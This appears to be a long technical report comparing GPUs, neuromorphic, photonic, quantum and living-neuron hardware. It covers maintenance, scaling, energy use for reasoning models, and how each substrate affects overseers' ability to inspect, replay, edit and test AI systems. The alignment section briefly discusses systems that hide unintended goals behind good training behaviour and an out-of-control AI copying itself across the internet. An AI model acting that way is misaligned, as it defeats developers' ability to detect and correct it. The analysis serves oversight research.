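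Oxygen diffuses only about 0.2 millimetres into dense living tissue, so a larger organoid tends to develop a dead core unless it has something like blood vessels. Flat cultures avoid this but take up more area as they grow. Electrodes also limit scaling. A system with 1,024 electrode channels and 800,000 neurons has one channel for about every 780 neurons, so a culture of a billion neurons would need about 1.3 million channels to keep that ratio.

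### Keeping a trained system working

Digital hardware also breaks down. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. These failures wasted time but didn't erase what the model had learned, because the team regularly saved the weights and could restart from the last saved file.

An analog chip can lose accuracy without any part failing, because its devices' conductances can drift. Renaudineau and colleagues set 3,456 memristive devices to conductances between 16 and 100 microsiemens. Of these, 94.1% had drifted by less than 3 microsiemens after 8 days, and 90.7% after 90 days. Most of the devices that drifted further had done so by day 8. The team's trained networks kept their accuracy for at least a month, which is encouraging, but they only had to distinguish four classes.

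Drift is easy to correct when all devices drift at the same rate. In phase-change memory, conductance typically falls in proportion to t^(−ν), where t is the time since programming and ν is a small number. If ν is 0.05, a device keeps about 59% of its one-minute conductance after 30 days, and multiplying every output by 1.7 corrects the loss. But if ν varies between 0.04 and 0.06 across devices, the same correction leaves some weights 11% too high and others 10% too low. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another kind of analog memory, tested for up to 60 days. Cells with more average drift also varied more, mainly because of differences between devices.

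Better devices would reduce the need for correction. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) reports phase-change devices with much less drift and an effective precision above 5 bits, compared with the usual 3 to 4.

Memristive devices also wear out after roughly a million to a billion write cycles, according to *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses*. That is enough for maintenance, since rewriting every weight daily, at ten cycles each time, would take about 270 years to reach a million cycles. Training wears the devices out much faster, and a million updates to the same weight could wear out a weak one. Renaudineau and colleagues reduced the wear by using single pulses below one volt, and four test devices still worked after 1.5 million pulses.

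Photonic chips need more frequent recalibration because temperature changes quickly. *Toward Lifelong-Sustainable Electronic-Photonic AI Systems via Extreme Efficiency, Reconfigurability, and Robustness* (2025) puts the overhead of one recalibration method at 0.1% to 5% of the chip's operating cycles. That is small if it holds for large processors, but it doesn't include the power that the stabilising circuits use continuously.

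A superconducting quantum computer has to stay cold. If it warms up, cooling it again typically takes a day or more, and its qubits may behave slightly differently afterwards. Operators also recalibrate it during normal use, often daily, because the best control signals change over time.

Neural cultures have the shortest working lives. Cortical Labs advertises up to six months for the neurons in its CL1, and FinalSpark reports up to about 100 days for its organoids. Laboratories have kept some flat cultures of rat neurons alive for more than a year. If each culture lasted six months, a fleet of 1,000 machines would need five or six replacements a day. A human culture takes about 80 days to mature, and each replacement would also need its own training.

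Replacement cultures would vary in quality, because cultures grown by the same protocol form different connections and some barely learn. Fischer and colleagues count self-repair among the advantages of biological systems, and a culture may well survive the loss of some cells, but self-repair doesn't necessarily preserve what the culture learned.

| Substrate | Copying a learned state | Main limits on size | Upkeep |
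|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | exact, from a file | links between chips, memory supply | replace failed chips and reload the weights |
| Digital neuromorphic chip | exact, from a file | few weights per chip, links between chips | much like a GPU |
| Memristive chip | approximate; harder after training in place | fewer than 100 million weights per chip | correct drift over days to months; limited writes |
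| Photonic processor | exact file, but each chip needs calibration | optical loss, number of wavelengths | constant stabilisation against temperature |
| Quantum computer | circuit settings exact; unknown quantum states impossible | wiring, control and error correction | constant cooling for superconducting qubits; frequent calibration |
| Neural culture | no present method | oxygen and nutrients, number of electrodes | constant life support; replace and retrain after months |

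## Alignment: how hardware affects inspection, testing and correction

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended. Alignment can fail if developers specify the wrong objective. *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (2025) gives the example of telling a system to minimise car-related injuries, which it could do by stopping everyone from driving. A system may also learn a goal nobody specified and still behave well throughout training. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of alignment, so developers need ways to inspect, test and correct what they have trained.

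Four properties of the hardware affect how well they can do this:

- whether people can read the system's internal states
- whether they can repeat a run exactly
- whether they can edit what the system learned, or restore an earlier version
- whether they can test identical copies

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once. A developer whose hardware has all four properties can rerun the same input, find the activations that led to the answer, change some weights, and check the repaired model on a thousand machines at once.

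Little research directly examines how unconventional hardware affects alignment. *Q-SafeML* (2025) says that safety "remains underexplored" in quantum machine learning, but it uses "safety" to mean detecting unreliable predictions, not wrong goals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which classifies ways to regulate AI through its chips, does not systematically cover neuromorphic, quantum or optical hardware. Wright and colleagues, who propose building networks into materials such as glass, answer their own questions about safety with "we do not know". Most claims about alignment on unconventional hardware are therefore inferences from how the hardware works.

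### Does hardware matter at all?

One view is that a system's goals depend on its algorithm and training, not its hardware. On this view, two machines that apply the same weights to the same inputs and get the same results have the same goals, whether they use transistors or light. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes roughly this view in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, last revised in July 2024. On whether algorithms with the features he worries about could run on a GPU, he writes, "Well, I don't really care."

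The opposing view is that hardware matters because it determines what overseers can see and change. According to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), changing the hardware can alter access control, isolation and observability even when the system's intended behaviour stays the same.

These views are compatible, since the first is about a system's goals and the second is about whether anyone can find out and fix them. But the first view is weakened by the fact that hardware limits which training methods are practical. For example, nobody can run backpropagation through a neural culture, so developers couldn't give it the training that teaches language models to follow instructions. As long as nobody can determine a system's goals from its algorithm, overseers will depend on the access that the hardware allows.

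| Substrate | Reading internal states | Repeating a run | Editing or restoring | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | everything | exact, with suitable software | yes | yes |
| Digital spiking chip | nearly everything, at some cost in performance | exact | yes | yes |
| Analog neuromorphic chip | spikes, few internal signals | approximate | approximate | near-copies |
| Photonic processor | only at the detectors | approximate | yes, if the weights are digital | near-copies |
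| Quantum computer | a few bits per run | only the statistics | settings yes, unknown states no | near-copies |
| Neural culture | spikes from a few neurons | no | no | no |

### Why GPU runs differ

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always chooses the most probable token, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

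The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the chip's generation and on the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch and still give a different result when the same request is processed in another batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Yuan and colleagues on 12 hardware and batch configurations. Accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9%, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models diverged on nearly every problem, usually within about 100 tokens.

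Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of additions so that it depends only on the size of the matrices. In seven test cases, three generations of Nvidia GPU then gave results identical to the last bit. With an earlier method that relied on higher precision, none of the seven cases matched on all three. The fix covers only the linear layers, but it suggests that results differ between GPUs mainly because of software choices, which developers can change.

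Some apparent hardware differences come from the test setup. Llama 3.2's standard prompt includes the date, so when test runs continued past midnight, the GPUs received different inputs. For up to 37.6% of prompts, this produced different answers that would otherwise have matched.

### Spiking chips

Digital spiking chips can be as repeatable as any computer. *Brian2Loihi* (2021) describes a software emulator of Intel's first Loihi chip that matched every spike of a 500-neuron network over 100,000 time steps. An overseer could therefore replay a run on an ordinary computer and examine it there, provided the emulator rounds numbers the same way the chip does. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) compares a fly-brain model on Loihi 2 with the same model in a standard simulator, and reports similar firing rates but some noticeable differences.

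Overseers can also inspect the chip directly. *Event-based attention and tracking on neuromorphic hardware* (2019) reports that software probes on Loihi can read spikes, voltages and weights, but that probing affects the chip's performance.

Spikes can be hard to interpret even when they can be recorded. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that explaining a decision would mean correlating spikes across millions of neurons, and that people could not understand the result. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) gives some reason to think this is too pessimistic. The researchers recorded several thousand neurons per layer in a spiking image classifier while it processed 10,000 images. For each neuron, they identified the group in the previous layer whose spikes tended to coincide with its own. The neuron was more likely to fire when more of that group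 fired together, and reliable information about the image's category appeared only in the rare moments when many fired at once. However, the classifier had only 11 million parameters, and the analysis showed only correlations.

Learning during use is a harder problem, because a chip that keeps adjusting its weights after installation no longer exactly matches the system that was inspected. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes asks whether developers would have to keep pausing such a system to analyse it again, and whether a less careful competitor would then overtake them.

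Kashif and colleagues suggest that chips report a weight-change ratio, the share of synapses that learning has modified in a given period. A sudden jump could reveal tampering or unexpected learning. But the ratio doesn't show what changed, and changes to a few important weights could matter more than changes to millions of others. Operators can avoid the problem by switching learning off, which makes the weights as fixed as those of a model running on a GPU.

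### Analog and photonic hardware

Analog chips usually output spikes but little of what happens between them. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) describes how the BrainScaleS wafer system stores spikes in a memory that the host computer reads after the run. *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) describes a test chip with 16 neurons, each with three measurable currents. The chip can output only one of these 48 currents at a time, so recording them all takes 48 runs, and because of noise no two runs would be exactly the same.

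Noise also means that debugging requires many repeated runs. If a fault appears at random in 1% of runs, engineers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 300 more without the fault to be fairly confident that a repair worked.

In most photonic processors, electronics handles the step between neural network layers, so an operator can log the intermediate values much as on a GPU. If a design computed several layers optically, its detectors would measure only the final result. Engineers could divert some light to measure the intermediate values, but diverting 1% at each of 100 points would leave only 37% for the computation.

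The glass block proposed by Wright and colleagues is an extreme case because its weights are part of the material. They expect damage over time and small differences between such devices to complicate both training from human feedback and removing unwanted knowledge. Correcting an error might require physically modifying the device.

### Quantum states

Measurement irreversibly destroys a superposition (*When Quantum Meets AI*, 2026), so nobody can pause a quantum computation, look at the whole state and let it continue. Researchers can instead use tomography, which reconstructs a state by preparing it many times and measuring the copies in different ways. For a general state of n qubits, the number of copies needed grows at least as fast as 4ⁿ. At one copy per microsecond, preparing 4ⁿ copies would take about 13 days for 20 qubits and about 36,000 years for 30 qubits. The result would describe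 only one moment in the processing of one input.

Narrower questions take far fewer runs. Estimating the average of one yes-or-no property to within about 1% takes roughly 10,000 runs, however many qubits there are. But the overseer has to know which property to ask about, and they wouldn't know to look for an unexpected goal. For a circuit small enough to simulate on a GPU, they could read every amplitude from the simulation instead.

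*Inherent interpretability provides inherent value in quantum machine learning* (Gili and Bradshaw, 2026) recommends building models whose structure guarantees some of their behaviour. For example, if rotating an image doesn't change its meaning, designers can build a circuit whose answer cannot change under rotation, so no one has to read the quantum state to check. This works only for properties that designers can express mathematically, and most of what people mean by good values probably can't be expressed that way.

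### Tissue that changes when tested

A culture like DishBrain's has about 800,000 neurons, read through 1,024 channels. If each channel picked up one neuron, overseers would see about 0.13% of the cells. In practice, a channel may pick up several neurons or none.

Tests of living neural cultures are also unreliable. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) argues that living neural tissue consumes its own structure as it computes, while silicon stays essentially unchanged through years of use. Even if that overstates the contrast, the pulses used to test a culture may also train it, and a second test would then be examining a slightly different system. Schottlender and colleagues say the field still lacks well-defined benchmarks and ways of encoding signals, which makes cultures hard to compare.

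### Is uncopyable learning safer?

Byrnes worries about an out-of-control AI copying itself around the internet. A system whose learning is tied to its hardware couldn't do that, and a thief couldn't steal it by downloading a file. Wright and colleagues see a similar advantage in fixed analog networks, which would learn little or nothing during use. Improvements would come in new generations of hardware, and people could choose the training data for each generation and test it before release.

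The drawback is that overseers can't back up a culture or test copies of it in parallel. If it learns something harmful, they can't return to last week's version. Rare faults are also hard to find. A culture that lives for six months has time for about 13,000 sessions of 20 minutes, even if it never rests. A fault that appears in fewer than about one session in 4,400 would probably not show up reliably in that time, and a clean record would be weak evidence about the next culture. A thousand copies of a software system can run the same number of sessions in under five hours.

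The protection against spreading is also incomplete, because a capable system could write ordinary software or teach a digital model to imitate it. On balance, uncopyable learning looks like a poor safety measure for anything powerful. Operators of digital systems can try to prevent copying with good security, but nobody can currently copy a trained cell culture for testing.

### Would brain-like hardware have human-like values?

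Some people hope that machines built like brains would care about what people care about. For a brain-like design to make AI safe, the chips would have to run brain-like algorithms, those algorithms would have to produce human-like values, and those values would have to be safe.

The link between chips and algorithms is weak. Byrnes calls an algorithm "brain-like" if it learns and plans in ways similar to those behind human intelligence, and he doesn't require spiking neurons. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he says he sees no sign that neuromorphic hardware will be relevant to artificial general intelligence. The language model on Loihi 2 was a fairly conventional network running on a brain-inspired chip.

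A brain-like algorithm wouldn't guarantee human-like values. Byrnes argues that all human desires, including compassion, come directly or indirectly from innate rewards centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. He compares this to MuZero, a program that learns through rewards and would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. A programmer who copied the brain's learning algorithm would still have to write the reward function and could put anything in it, so he expects brain-like AI to have "radically nonhuman motivations" by default.

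Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker dispute his account of the brain and think that much more of the mind's structure is innate. But if they are right, developers would have to copy even more of it to get human values.

Byrnes's account gives little reason to expect human values from DishBrain's cultures, even though they contained human neurons. The cells were cortical, with no brainstem or childhood experience, and the experimenters chose the feedback they received.

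Human-like values would not necessarily be safe. People lie, seek power and mistreat outsiders, and a system that thought much faster than a person might do more damage with the same motives.

### Rules that count operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Ten thousand B200 chips would reach that total in about five days at peak speed. Kashif and colleagues argue that such thresholds could miss neuromorphic systems, which compute with spikes.

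Their main example doesn't support this well. They cite NorthPole's energy efficiency when running a language model, but the Act counts operations during training. NorthPole also runs ordinary networks, whose operations are easy to count, and most large spiking language models depend on earlier training on GPUs. The gap would become serious if someone trained a powerful model entirely on unconventional hardware.

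Regulators would then have to decide what to count. The number of multiplications a photonic core performs is easy to calculate from the size of its matrix, but an analog multiplication is not obviously a floating-point operation. A quantum circuit with 60 qubits and 10 million gates performs 10⁷ operations if each gate counts once, but about 10²⁵, enough to cross the threshold, if each gate counts as an update to all 2⁶⁰ amplitudes.

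Living tissue has no equivalent operation. If regulators counted synaptic events instead, a human brain with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, at one spike per second, would have between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ events in its first twenty years. That total is well below the threshold, so a limit designed for GPUs could exempt a biological system as capable as a person.

Kashif and colleagues propose that regulators require manufacturers to publish energy per inference on a standard benchmark. This metric would work on any hardware, but it measures only efficiency. An efficient system could be more dangerous because more people could afford to run it. Capability tests would be a better common measure. The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission classify a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than training compute.

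### The moral status of neural tissue

A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. Whether neural cultures could have moral status probably depends on whether they can feel anything, and there is no accepted test for feeling in tissue that cannot report its experience. Feeling seems unlikely in a flat culture, which has no body and little of a brain's organisation. The number of neurons alone gives less reason to doubt it, since a culture of 800,000 neurons has about as many as a honeybee's brain.

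If a culture could suffer, some ordinary safety work would become hard to justify. Developers test AI systems by putting them in difficult situations, often thousands of times. DishBrain's cultures received random stimulation after every miss, and nobody knows whether such a signal could be unpleasant for a more developed organoid. Resetting would also be a problem, because the only sure way to reset a culture is to destroy it and grow another, whereas a developer can reset a digital model by reloading a file.

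Researchers could reduce the risk of causing suffering by keeping cultures small, avoiding signals that resemble pain and agreeing in advance when to stop an experiment. Larger and better organised tissue would probably be more capable, which would make testing more important, but also more likely to have feelings, which would make these limits more restrictive.

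## What reasoning-heavy AI demands and what has been shown

A reasoning model works on a hard question by writing thousands of tokens before it answers. It has to write them one at a time because each token depends on all the earlier ones, and the text it has to consult keeps growing. In tests by Chung and colleagues, models averaged 6,988 tokens per response on graduate-level science questions with reasoning on, and 717 in ordinary conversation with reasoning off.

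Reasoning uses more energy mostly because it generates more tokens. Luo and colleagues tested a model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with its "thinking" mode on and off. Thinking raised the average length from 5,991 to 10,506 tokens and the server's energy use from 178 to 313 kilojoules per problem, while energy per token hardly changed. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that energy correlates more strongly with the number of tokens generated (0.70 to 0.79) than with the number of weights a model uses for each token (0.28 to 0.52). Energy per token still varied by a factor of 3 to 10, so the token count alone doesn't show which model is efficient.

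### Why models write out their steps

Almost all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Qwen 3 32B has 64, so it applies 64 layers of computation to each token, however hard the question is. Some problems need a chain of steps that grows with the length of the input. Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups in a row, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 3. The ball moves to position 1, stays there during the second swap, and then moves to position 3. Following the ball this way through a thousand swaps takes a thousand steps.

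In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a fixed-depth transformer with limited numerical precision can't solve this problem in one pass for arbitrarily long lists of swaps, unless a widely believed conjecture about circuits is false. The model can get around this limit by writing down the ball's position after each swap, because each new token then depends only on the last written position and the next swap. They also proved that transformers allowed a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them.

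Generating 7,000 tokens with 64 layers each means running about 450,000 layers in sequence, far more than an analog signal could survive. But choosing a token is a digital step, which discards errors in the probabilities unless they are large enough to change the token. If one token in 10,000 contained a fatal mistake, about 7% of 700-token answers and half of 7,000-token answers would fail. These estimates are pessimistic because models can correct some mistakes, but a short test could easily miss a noise problem that ruins long reasoning.

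Some recurrent models have a similar depth limit. Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal proved this for models whose gates depend only on the current input. The language model on Intel's Loihi 2 chip appears to belong to this class, so it would also have to write out its steps.

### The key-value cache

Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, so it uses each weight it loads for many tokens, and arithmetic limits the speed. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and memory traffic limits the speed.

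Each attention layer turns every token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. A new token produces a query, which the layer compares with all the earlier keys to decide how much of each value to use:

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here q is the query, K and V contain the keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model stores them in the key-value cache. Without the cache, the model would process the whole text again for each new token. A 7,000-token answer would then require about 24.5 million passes over single tokens instead of 7,000.

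The cache grows by a fixed amount per token. Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers with 8 sets of keys and values each, 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes per number, which gives

$$2 \times 64 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 262{,}144\ \text{bytes}$$

The cache therefore averages about 0.92 gigabytes over a 7,035-token answer. With 128 requests in progress, the caches fill about 118 gigabytes, roughly all the memory a 180-gigabyte B200 has left after loading 64 gigabytes of weights, so the batch on the science questions could not have been larger.

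| Memory reads per token, excluding prompts | Conversation, batch of 512 | Science questions, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.13 GB | 0.50 GB |
| Key-value cache | 0.08 GB | 0.92 GB |

A larger batch reduces only the weight reads, so reasoning at length weakens the GPU's main way of saving energy.

### How much could cheaper arithmetic save?

If arithmetic takes a share f of the energy, a device that did arithmetic for nothing would still leave a share 1 − f. The total could fall by a factor of at most

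$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

For Qwen 3 32B, two operations per weight at the B200's nameplate figure come to about 0.03 joules per token.

| Case | Total per token | Arithmetic | f | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, conversation | 0.151 J | 0.028 J | 19% | 1.23 times |
| B200, science questions | 0.312 J | 0.028 J | 9% | 1.10 times |
| H100, one user | 12.85 J | 0.045 J | 0.4% | 1.004 times |

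These shares are rough. The nameplate figure includes some energy that isn't used for arithmetic, but arithmetic units also waste power when they are partly idle. Counting two operations per weight leaves out attention, which adds about 12% to the arithmetic on the science questions. Including the rest of the server would make f smaller.

*The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* offers a partial check. Its formula for energy per token on Nvidia's GB300, a close relative of the B200, adds about 0.12 joules per gigabyte of weights, 0.19 joules per gigabyte of cache, 200 watts multiplied by the time each token takes, and a small constant. The formula has no separate term for arithmetic, but the constant rises from 0.010 joules for a 7-billion-parameter model to 0.017 for a 14-billion-parameter one, roughly as the energy used for arithmetic would. Extrapolating to 32 billion parameters gives a constant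 of 0.04 joules, close to the nameplate estimate.

For the science questions, the weights then account for 0.06 joules, the cache for 0.17, the time for at least 0.04 and the constant for 0.04, and the total of 0.31 matches the measurement. For conversation, the same sum gives 0.08 joules, about half the measured value, partly because Chung and colleagues included the energy for reading prompts and the formula doesn't. The formula also comes from smaller models and batches of at most 32, so the exact match for the science questions is weak evidence that it applies here. If memory traffic does take about three quarters of the energy, eliminating it could cut the total by up to a factor of four, while arithmetic that used no energy would save about a tenth.

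### Which hardware addresses the larger cost

Photonic processors reduce the energy needed for arithmetic but leave the weights and the cache in electronic memory. No known quantum computing method reduces the energy a language model uses for either arithmetic or memory.

Neuromorphic and in-memory chips store weights where they compute with them, which addresses the smaller part of the memory traffic in long reasoning. The larger part comes from the key-value cache, which is harder to handle this way because it changes with every token. Qwen 3 32B adds 131,072 numbers to the cache per token. If a memristive chip needed ten one-microsecond rounds to set each device, writing those numbers one by one would take 1.3 seconds per token. Such chips would probably keep the cache in digital memory.

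The recurrent model in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* avoids the cache by carrying forward only 1,024 numbers in each block. But a fixed-size state can't retain every detail of a growing text, and a long proof may depend on a detail from thousands of tokens earlier.

Living tissue stores its connection strengths and recent activity in the same place, so in principle it could avoid both kinds of traffic. But the tasks tried so far are too unlike language for a useful energy comparison.

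Software is reducing the same demands on existing chips. Patel and Singh calculate that a 128,000-token cache takes 68.7 gigabytes in LLaMA-2 7B but 17.2 in the slightly larger LLaMA-3 8B, which shares each set of keys and values among several queries. Latent attention compresses the cache about tenfold. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. Diffusion language models fill in a block of tokens together. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* combines this approach with on-chip memory.

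Memory makers are also adding arithmetic circuits to memory chips. Patel and Singh cite a simulation of AttAcc, a design that leaves most of a model on a GPU and moves attention into the memory. In the simulation, a conventional system with the same memory capacity used up to 2.67 times as much energy as AttAcc.

### Cerebras and Groq

The nearer competitors to GPUs are digital chips that keep the weights in fast on-chip memory. According to Patel and Singh, Groq's 576-chip system runs a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at about 300 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as an H100. At that speed, a 7,000-token answer would take 23 seconds instead of almost four minutes. The system uses between 1 and 3 joules per token, which is low for such a fast service, but a B200 serving many requests at once uses less energy per token on a model half the size. In December 2025 Nvidia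 licensed Groq's technology in a deal reportedly worth about $20 billion.

Cerebras makes one chip out of a whole silicon wafer. The WSE-3 has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, which it can read about 2,600 times as fast as a B200 GPU can read its own memory. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028, in a deal worth more than $10 billion, partly to serve reasoning models that write long outputs. The deal is strong evidence that customers will pay for faster reasoning on hardware other than GPUs.

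It is weaker evidence about energy, because the cache shares on-chip memory with the weights. At 8 bits per number, Qwen 3 32B would leave 12 gigabytes free on one wafer, enough for about 26 reasoning requests of average length. A Cerebras system draws about 23 kilowatts, so to match a B200 server's energy use of about 0.55 joules per token, it would have to generate about 1,600 tokens per second for each of those requests. Linking several wafers would leave more room for caches but also draw more power.

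### Quantum circuits inside language models

In November 2026, Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues, in *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, replaced 8 of the 48 blocks in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen language model with a single module that uses a quantum processor. The module divides the model's 2,048 activations among 32 circuits of 8 qubits each, encodes them as rotation angles, and measures 64 averages from each circuit. A small trained matrix turns those averages into outputs.

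The module has 145,281 trainable parameters and replaces about 5 billion. Perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text rose only from 8.67 to 8.75, but the replaced blocks were among the model's least important, and deleting one of them outright raised perplexity only to 8.79. An ordinary neural network of the same size did slightly better in nearly every comparison. In a single training run, circuits frozen at random angles also beat the trained ones. About 90% of the module's parameters are in the ordinary matrix after the circuits, so the circuits may be acting much like a reservoir, supplying fixed nonlinear functions for the matrix to combine.

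The team trained and scored the module with simulated circuits, then ran the circuits on a 156-qubit IBM processor for two outputs of 15 tokens each, with GPUs running the rest of the model. Any computer can simulate 8 qubits, and Amoussou and colleagues claim no quantum advantage. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 2-qubit circuits in an 8-billion-parameter model, and likewise presents it as a test of feasibility.

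*Trainable Quantum-Native Language Models* (2026) uses quantum hardware for much more of the work. The model keeps its memory in a quantum state and gets each character's probability from measurements. Given the prompt "t wa", the processor produced an "r", an unprintable control character and a "1". The paper says this output isn't evidence of language quality.

### Light and attention

Photonic hardware has made more progress, even with attention, where both factors in each product keep changing. Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, built an interferometer that multiplies two changing signed numbers with the identity

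$$(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2 = 4ab$$

One light path receives the sum of a and b, the other receives the difference, and a pair of detectors subtracts the square of the difference from the square of the sum. For a = 3 and b = −2, that gives 1 − 25 = −24, which is four times the product, −6.

Ning and colleagues report image processing and transformer-based content generation. They project 4.6 trillion operations per joule when both inputs keep changing, about twice the B200's rated efficiency. But the prototype uses slow heaters, and each cell multiplies four pairs of numbers every 80 microseconds. At that rate, one cell would need about a week to do the arithmetic for one token of Qwen 3 32B.

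A different chip, described in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*, ran the main matrix operations of BERT-mini, a four-layer language model, in 16-by-16 blocks. It sorted news stories into four categories with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for the electronic version. That 2.5-point loss is tolerable when a model gives one short answer, but it does not show how the chip would perform over thousands of tokens, each dependent on the ones before it.

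### The largest demonstrations so far

| Hardware | Language or reasoning task | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | 70-billion-parameter model, about 300 tokens per second per user | measured |
| NorthPole (digital, no spikes) | 8-billion-parameter model serving 28 users | measured |
| Loihi 2 | 370-million-parameter model generating text | energy measured on a preliminary system; accuracy simulated on a GPU |
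| Photonic | small language models, including BERT on Lightmatter's processor | measured |
| Photonic with GPU | Llama-7B reading prompts (Tomich and colleagues) | simulated |
| Photonic | model with 530 billion parameters | estimated |
| Quantum with GPUs | 8 of 48 blocks in a 30-billion-parameter model, two 15-token outputs (Amoussou and colleagues) | measured |
| Quantum | classifying film reviews with about 60 logical qubits | memory advantage proved in the worst case; qubits calculated |
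| Brain organoid | telling eight speakers apart by their vowels | measured, with trained software |

Model size is a poor guide to how much of the computation ran on the unusual hardware. The 30-billion-parameter entry ran mostly on GPUs, whereas the much smaller Loihi 2 model ran almost entirely on neuromorphic chips. The largest spiking language model, with 76 billion parameters, isn't in the table because its developers used GPUs.

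Of the results here from outside digital chips, Amoussou and colleagues' test on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, comes closest to a standard reasoning result. The original model scored 72.8%. It scored 66.3% with one of its more important blocks deleted and 71.5% with that block replaced by circuits. But the circuits were simulated, and WinoGrande needs only a short answer, which is very different from solving a competition problem over 10,000 tokens.

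### Experiments that could change the picture

Neuromorphic chips have their best chance of competing with GPUs in a robot or portable device that reasons for one user. The Loihi 2 model would take nearly three minutes and use 2.8 kilojoules to generate a 7,000-token answer, so a real test needs a far more capable model. Researchers could run a recurrent reasoning model with several billion parameters on neuromorphic chips and measure the energy drawn from the wall for each mathematics problem it solves correctly. They should compare it with an equally accurate 4-bit model serving one user on a small GPU.

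Photonics is most promising for reading very long prompts, where arithmetic takes a much larger share of the energy. A convincing experiment would have a photonic system read 100,000-token documents with a model of at least 7 billion parameters, then answer questions about them. The experiment should include converters, memory and the host computer in its measurements, and compare the system with a current GPU using 8-bit arithmetic. Success would help with document analysis more than with long written reasoning.

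A quantum computer is more likely to help a reasoning model as a tool than as a replacement for its layers. The model could plan a chemistry investigation and send the hardest molecular simulations to the quantum computer. To test whether this helps, researchers could give two copies of a model the same chemistry problems and the same energy budget, one with an error-corrected quantum computer and the other with the best classical simulation software. To show a benefit, the copy with the quantum computer would have to solve more problems, including some whose answers laboratory measurements can confirm.

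The case for living neurons depends on whether they can learn a rule from a few examples and then apply it repeatedly. As a small test using the cup problem, researchers could train a culture on single swaps of three cups, then feed each answer back as the next input for ten swaps in a row. A guess would be right a third of the time. If one mistake spoiled the rest, the culture would need about 93% accuracy on each swap to get the final answer right more than half the time. Researchers could measure how much the neurons contributed by repeating the test with the same electronics and software connected to a simple simulated reservoir instead of the culture.
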